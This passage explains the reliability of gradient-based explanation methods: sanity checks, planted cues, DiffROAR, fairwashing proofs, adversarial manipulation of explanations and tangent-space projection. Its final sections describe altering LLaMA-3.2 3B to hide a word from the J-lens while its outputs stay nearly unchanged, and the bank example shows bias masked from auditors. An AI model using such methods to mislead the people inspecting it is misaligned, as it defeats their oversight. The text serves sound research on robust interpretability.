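Passing shows very little, since random numbers that depended on the weights would also pass. The test can also be unfair to a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data, so it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test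 to a newer kind of image classifier, one type of correlation showed more similarity than the other.

Cohen and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer test to Latent Shift. Its maps lost correlation with the original map faster than those of the three gradient-based methods they compared it with, which shows that the maps depend on the classifier. But the decoder keeps its trained weights throughout, so even a random classifier can produce realistic changes to an X-ray. Looking at a few image series made with a random classifier shows how convincing a meaningless explanation can be.

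### Planted cues

Someone who builds the dataset knows what the network must use and can check whether the explanation finds it. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images by stacking two halves in random order. One half contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes.

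The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers. Even so, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves of the image, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

They call this *feature leakage*: the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. A simplified version shows how it arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and all the others are zero. The function

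$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, so it separates positions that can matter from positions that never do, but doesn't show which one mattered this time. Shah and colleagues prove that, for data like these, a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the largest possible margin between the classes and still have equally large gradients at all the positions that can matter. In their experiment, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved this way.

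This is a failure only if someone reads the gradient as an attribution, because writing a digit over the square could change the network's answer.

Real photographs have no planted answer, so Shah and colleagues also devised a test called *DiffROAR*. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top $k$% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom $k$%. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the accuracies:

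$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

Retraining matters because the original network was not trained on images with most pixels missing and might fail on them for that reason alone. A positive score means pixels with larger gradients carry more information about the class. A random ranking scores zero on average.

The researchers averaged five runs for each setting. Ordinary networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but on small pictures of clothes their scores were mostly no better than those for a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, their scores were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised them.

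These results are strong evidence against treating the pixels with the largest gradient entries in an ordinary network as the most important. They are weaker evidence about the direction as a whole, because the ranking discards the signs and the test doesn't involve moving an image along the gradient. A retrained network may also use information that the original ignored.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels in one set of digits by the shape of the data manifold alone, without using the classifier. In an earlier version of the retraining test, this ranking did better than all four explanation methods they tried. A good score in such a test therefore shows that the selected pixels are informative, but doesn't establish that the classifier uses them.

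### Asking people to predict the model

If an explanation is meant to help people understand a model, it should help them predict the model's behaviour. In a fair test, one group sees an image, its explanation, and two edited versions of the image, and predicts which edit will raise the model's score more. A second group answers the same questions without explanations. The edits should include some that the explanation wasn't designed to illustrate. If both groups do equally well, the explanation hasn't helped people understand the model, even if they like it.

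Many studies measure something easier than people's ability to predict. The radiologists who tried Latent Shift rated their confidence, and Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare pictures without telling them that these were explanations. In 300 comparisons, participants judged that input times gradient highlighted the object better 217 times and that the plain gradient did 36 times. This is clear evidence about how the maps look, but it doesn't show that input times gradient would help people predict anything, because it is one of the methods that keep the object's outline when the weights are random.

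### Models that agree on every real input

A direction can do well in these checks and still give a misleading picture of how a model treats real data. Suppose all real data satisfy $x_1=x_2$. The functions $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ then agree on every real input, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. So does every function of the form

$$f(x)=x_1+\lambda(x_1-x_2),\qquad\nabla f=(1+\lambda,\,-\lambda),$$

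because the second term is zero whenever $x_1=x_2$. With $\lambda=100$, the direction of greatest change is $(0.71,-0.70)$, which raises one input and lowers the other.

This direction predicts the output's change exactly at every step size. It stays the same at nearby inputs and on new data, it outperforms any control direction, and it changes when $\lambda$ is randomised. These results are correct, because the function does respond this way. But no real input moves in that direction, and we can't determine $\lambda$ from accuracy on real data. Planting a cue doesn't help either, because it tests the explanation method on a different network.

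Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside a space with $D$ dimensions. Take any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h$. After rescaling, another classifier $\tilde g$ exists such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^D\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac dD .$$

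The proof uses coordinates whose first $d$ axes run along the surface. The values on the surface fix the slopes in these $d$ directions, but the other $D-d$ slopes are free, so one can set them equal to the target. The rescaling keeps each of the $d$ remaining squared errors to at most 1, which gives the bound. For digits on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels, the bound is about 0.01. In the two-input example it is 0.5, which is much weaker.

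Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that discriminates against women. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the gradient shows the bias. The bank then adds a third input, the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income. It also adds the term $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the model. This term is zero for every applicant, so no score changes, but the gradient becomes $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. Gender now looks negligible next to the two financial inputs.

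The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that a network can learn it. The researchers therefore trained image classifiers to imitate existing ones while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading explanations under three methods: gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients.

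### Inputs that look the same

An attacker who can't alter the model may still be able to alter the input. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for faint changes to a photograph that would change the explanation but not the predicted class. In one case the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the pixels ranked most important were now in a cloud above the truck instead of on the truck. Such changes disrupted the explanations far more than random noise of the same size. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack of the three explanation methods tested.

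Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new explanation. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog so that it received the explanation for a picture of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

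Curvature can make the gradient turn sharply even when the output barely changes. After a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient is approximately $\nabla f(x)+H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$ at $x$. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, the output stays almost the same, but $H\delta$ can be large enough to turn the gradient. Suppose the output is constant along a circle of radius 0.01. The gradient is always perpendicular to the circle, so moving a quarter of the way round turns it by 90 degrees. The input is then only 0.014 from where it started, and the output is the same.

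Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a limit for networks that use *softplus*, a smooth substitute for ReLU whose sharpness is set by a number $\beta$. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to unit length, and $p$ and $p_0$ are nearby inputs with the same output, then

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of constant output. Lowering $\beta$ therefore limits how far an attacker can turn the explanation. They kept the ReLU network for predictions and used softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, only to compute explanations. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images and took a single backward pass. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed one pass for each noisy copy. Both methods also resisted attacks designed against them better than the unsmoothed versions did.

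In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) split an explanation into parts that pass through different directions in a hidden layer, which lets them separate the original explanation from the part that the manipulation added.

Smoothing does not protect against an altered model. The function $x_1+100(x_1-x_2)$ has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging over noisy copies of the input leaves the misleading direction unchanged. Altering a photograph instead of the model causes a different problem. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity both before and after they alter the photograph. The sensitivity itself changes abruptly between the two images.

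### Projecting onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of an explanation that lies along the data manifold. At each real input, the directions that stay on the manifold to first order form its *tangent space*. If $P$ is the projection onto this space, the corrected gradient is $P\,\nabla f(x)$. When all data satisfy $x_1=x_2$,

$$P=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda\\-\lambda\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

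for every value of $\lambda$. Functions that agree on the manifold always have the same projected gradient, because their slopes along it must be equal. In the bank example, the projected gradient is $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$ with or without the extra term, so the bias against women is visible again.

With real images, one has to estimate the tangent space. For digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the researchers used the directions that most change the output of an autoencoder's decoder, which took 48 hours on four graphics processors. After projection onto the tangent space, the explanations of the original and altered networks looked alike and were less noisy than before. Training a network to falsify the projected explanations directly was much less successful.

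Bordt and colleagues tested whether explanations near the tangent space are also more readable. They measured the fraction

$$\frac{\|P\,E\|}{\|E\|}$$

for an explanation $E$. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ the number of pixels. Their main set of digits came from a generative model with $k=10$ and $d=1{,}024$, so the tangent spaces were known exactly and the random score was about 0.1. The gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.31, input times gradient 0.40, and the gradient of an adversarially trained network 0.68. Since the squares of the two parts add up to the squared length, only about 10% of the ordinary gradient's squared length lay in the tangent space, compared with 46% for the robust network.

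The ordinary gradient beat the random score on all six datasets, but it always scored lower than SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and input times gradient. The researchers also split digit explanations into two parts. The tangent part was structured. For a 3, for example, it marked where extra strokes would make an 8. The other part was scattered spots. In 600 comparisons, participants called the tangent part more structured 580 times and never chose the other part.

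Training a network to be accurate doesn't ensure this alignment. In one experiment, the alignment rose quickly at the start of training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can make no errors even though its gradient is tangent to the manifold for about half the inputs and perpendicular to it for the rest.

Projecting a direction onto the tangent space makes visual inspection an even less reliable test, because a random vector also looks structured after projection. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. After projecting a direction, a user should repeat the test with random weights.

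The projection also hides real differences between models. Suppose two sensors normally give equal readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ have different gradients but identical projected gradients, even though only $f=x_1$ keeps working if the second sensor fails. The projected direction is therefore better for understanding how a model treats ordinary inputs, and the unprojected direction is better for studying faults or attacks.

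### The Jacobian lens off the manifold

The same weakness affects language models, whose activations also fill only a small part of the available space. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the J-lens, which averages Jacobians. Each Jacobian includes the model's response to changes that move an activation off the manifold, and the model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine those responses.

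Let $f$ be the part of the network after layer $\ell$, and let $B$ be any matrix that, at almost every activation, maps all directions tangent to the manifold to zero. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, another smooth function agrees with $f$ on all real activations but has average Jacobian $J_\ell+B$.

How serious this is depends on the manifold's shape. If the activations filled a flat surface through the origin, each activation $h$ would be tangent to it at every point. Then $Bh=0$, so a real activation's word list could not change, although the J-lens vectors used for steering could. On a curved manifold such as a circle, no direction is tangent at every point, so $B$ can be any matrix and the word lists can change too.

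To test whether a real model could behave this way, the researchers altered LLaMA-3.2 3B to hide a word from the J-lens. For a sentence about fruit flies and a banana, "banana" fell to rank 83 in the lens's list and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to first. The model's most likely continuation stayed the same, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions was only about 0.0006. The lens's readout can therefore be misleading even when the model's outputs barely change. The test covered one word in one sentence and took deliberate effort, so it doesn't show that this happens in models that nobody has altered for the purpose.

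Mackey and colleagues tried the remedy used for images, projecting each Jacobian onto the tangent space before averaging. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the resulting lens found the expected words much less reliably than the original J-lens. The individual projected Jacobians were not unusually small, but in the middle and late layers they increasingly cancelled out when averaged. Much of the J-lens's usefulness therefore comes from responses off the manifold. The researchers suspect that ordinary training makes these responses informative, though nothing guarantees it.

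Projecting the activation instead and reading it with the unmodified lens worked better. For Qwen-2.5 7B, this improved results on five of six sets of test questions and left the sixth about the same. It helped on some sets in the other two models, but made arithmetic results worse in LLaMA. It also doesn't protect against manipulation, because the lens still contains the off-manifold responses.

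A user who has reason to distrust a model can compare the J-lens with methods that use only the activations, such as the logit lens or a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled concept in the activations). The theorem doesn't apply to these methods, because they don't depend on how the model would respond to activations that never occur.
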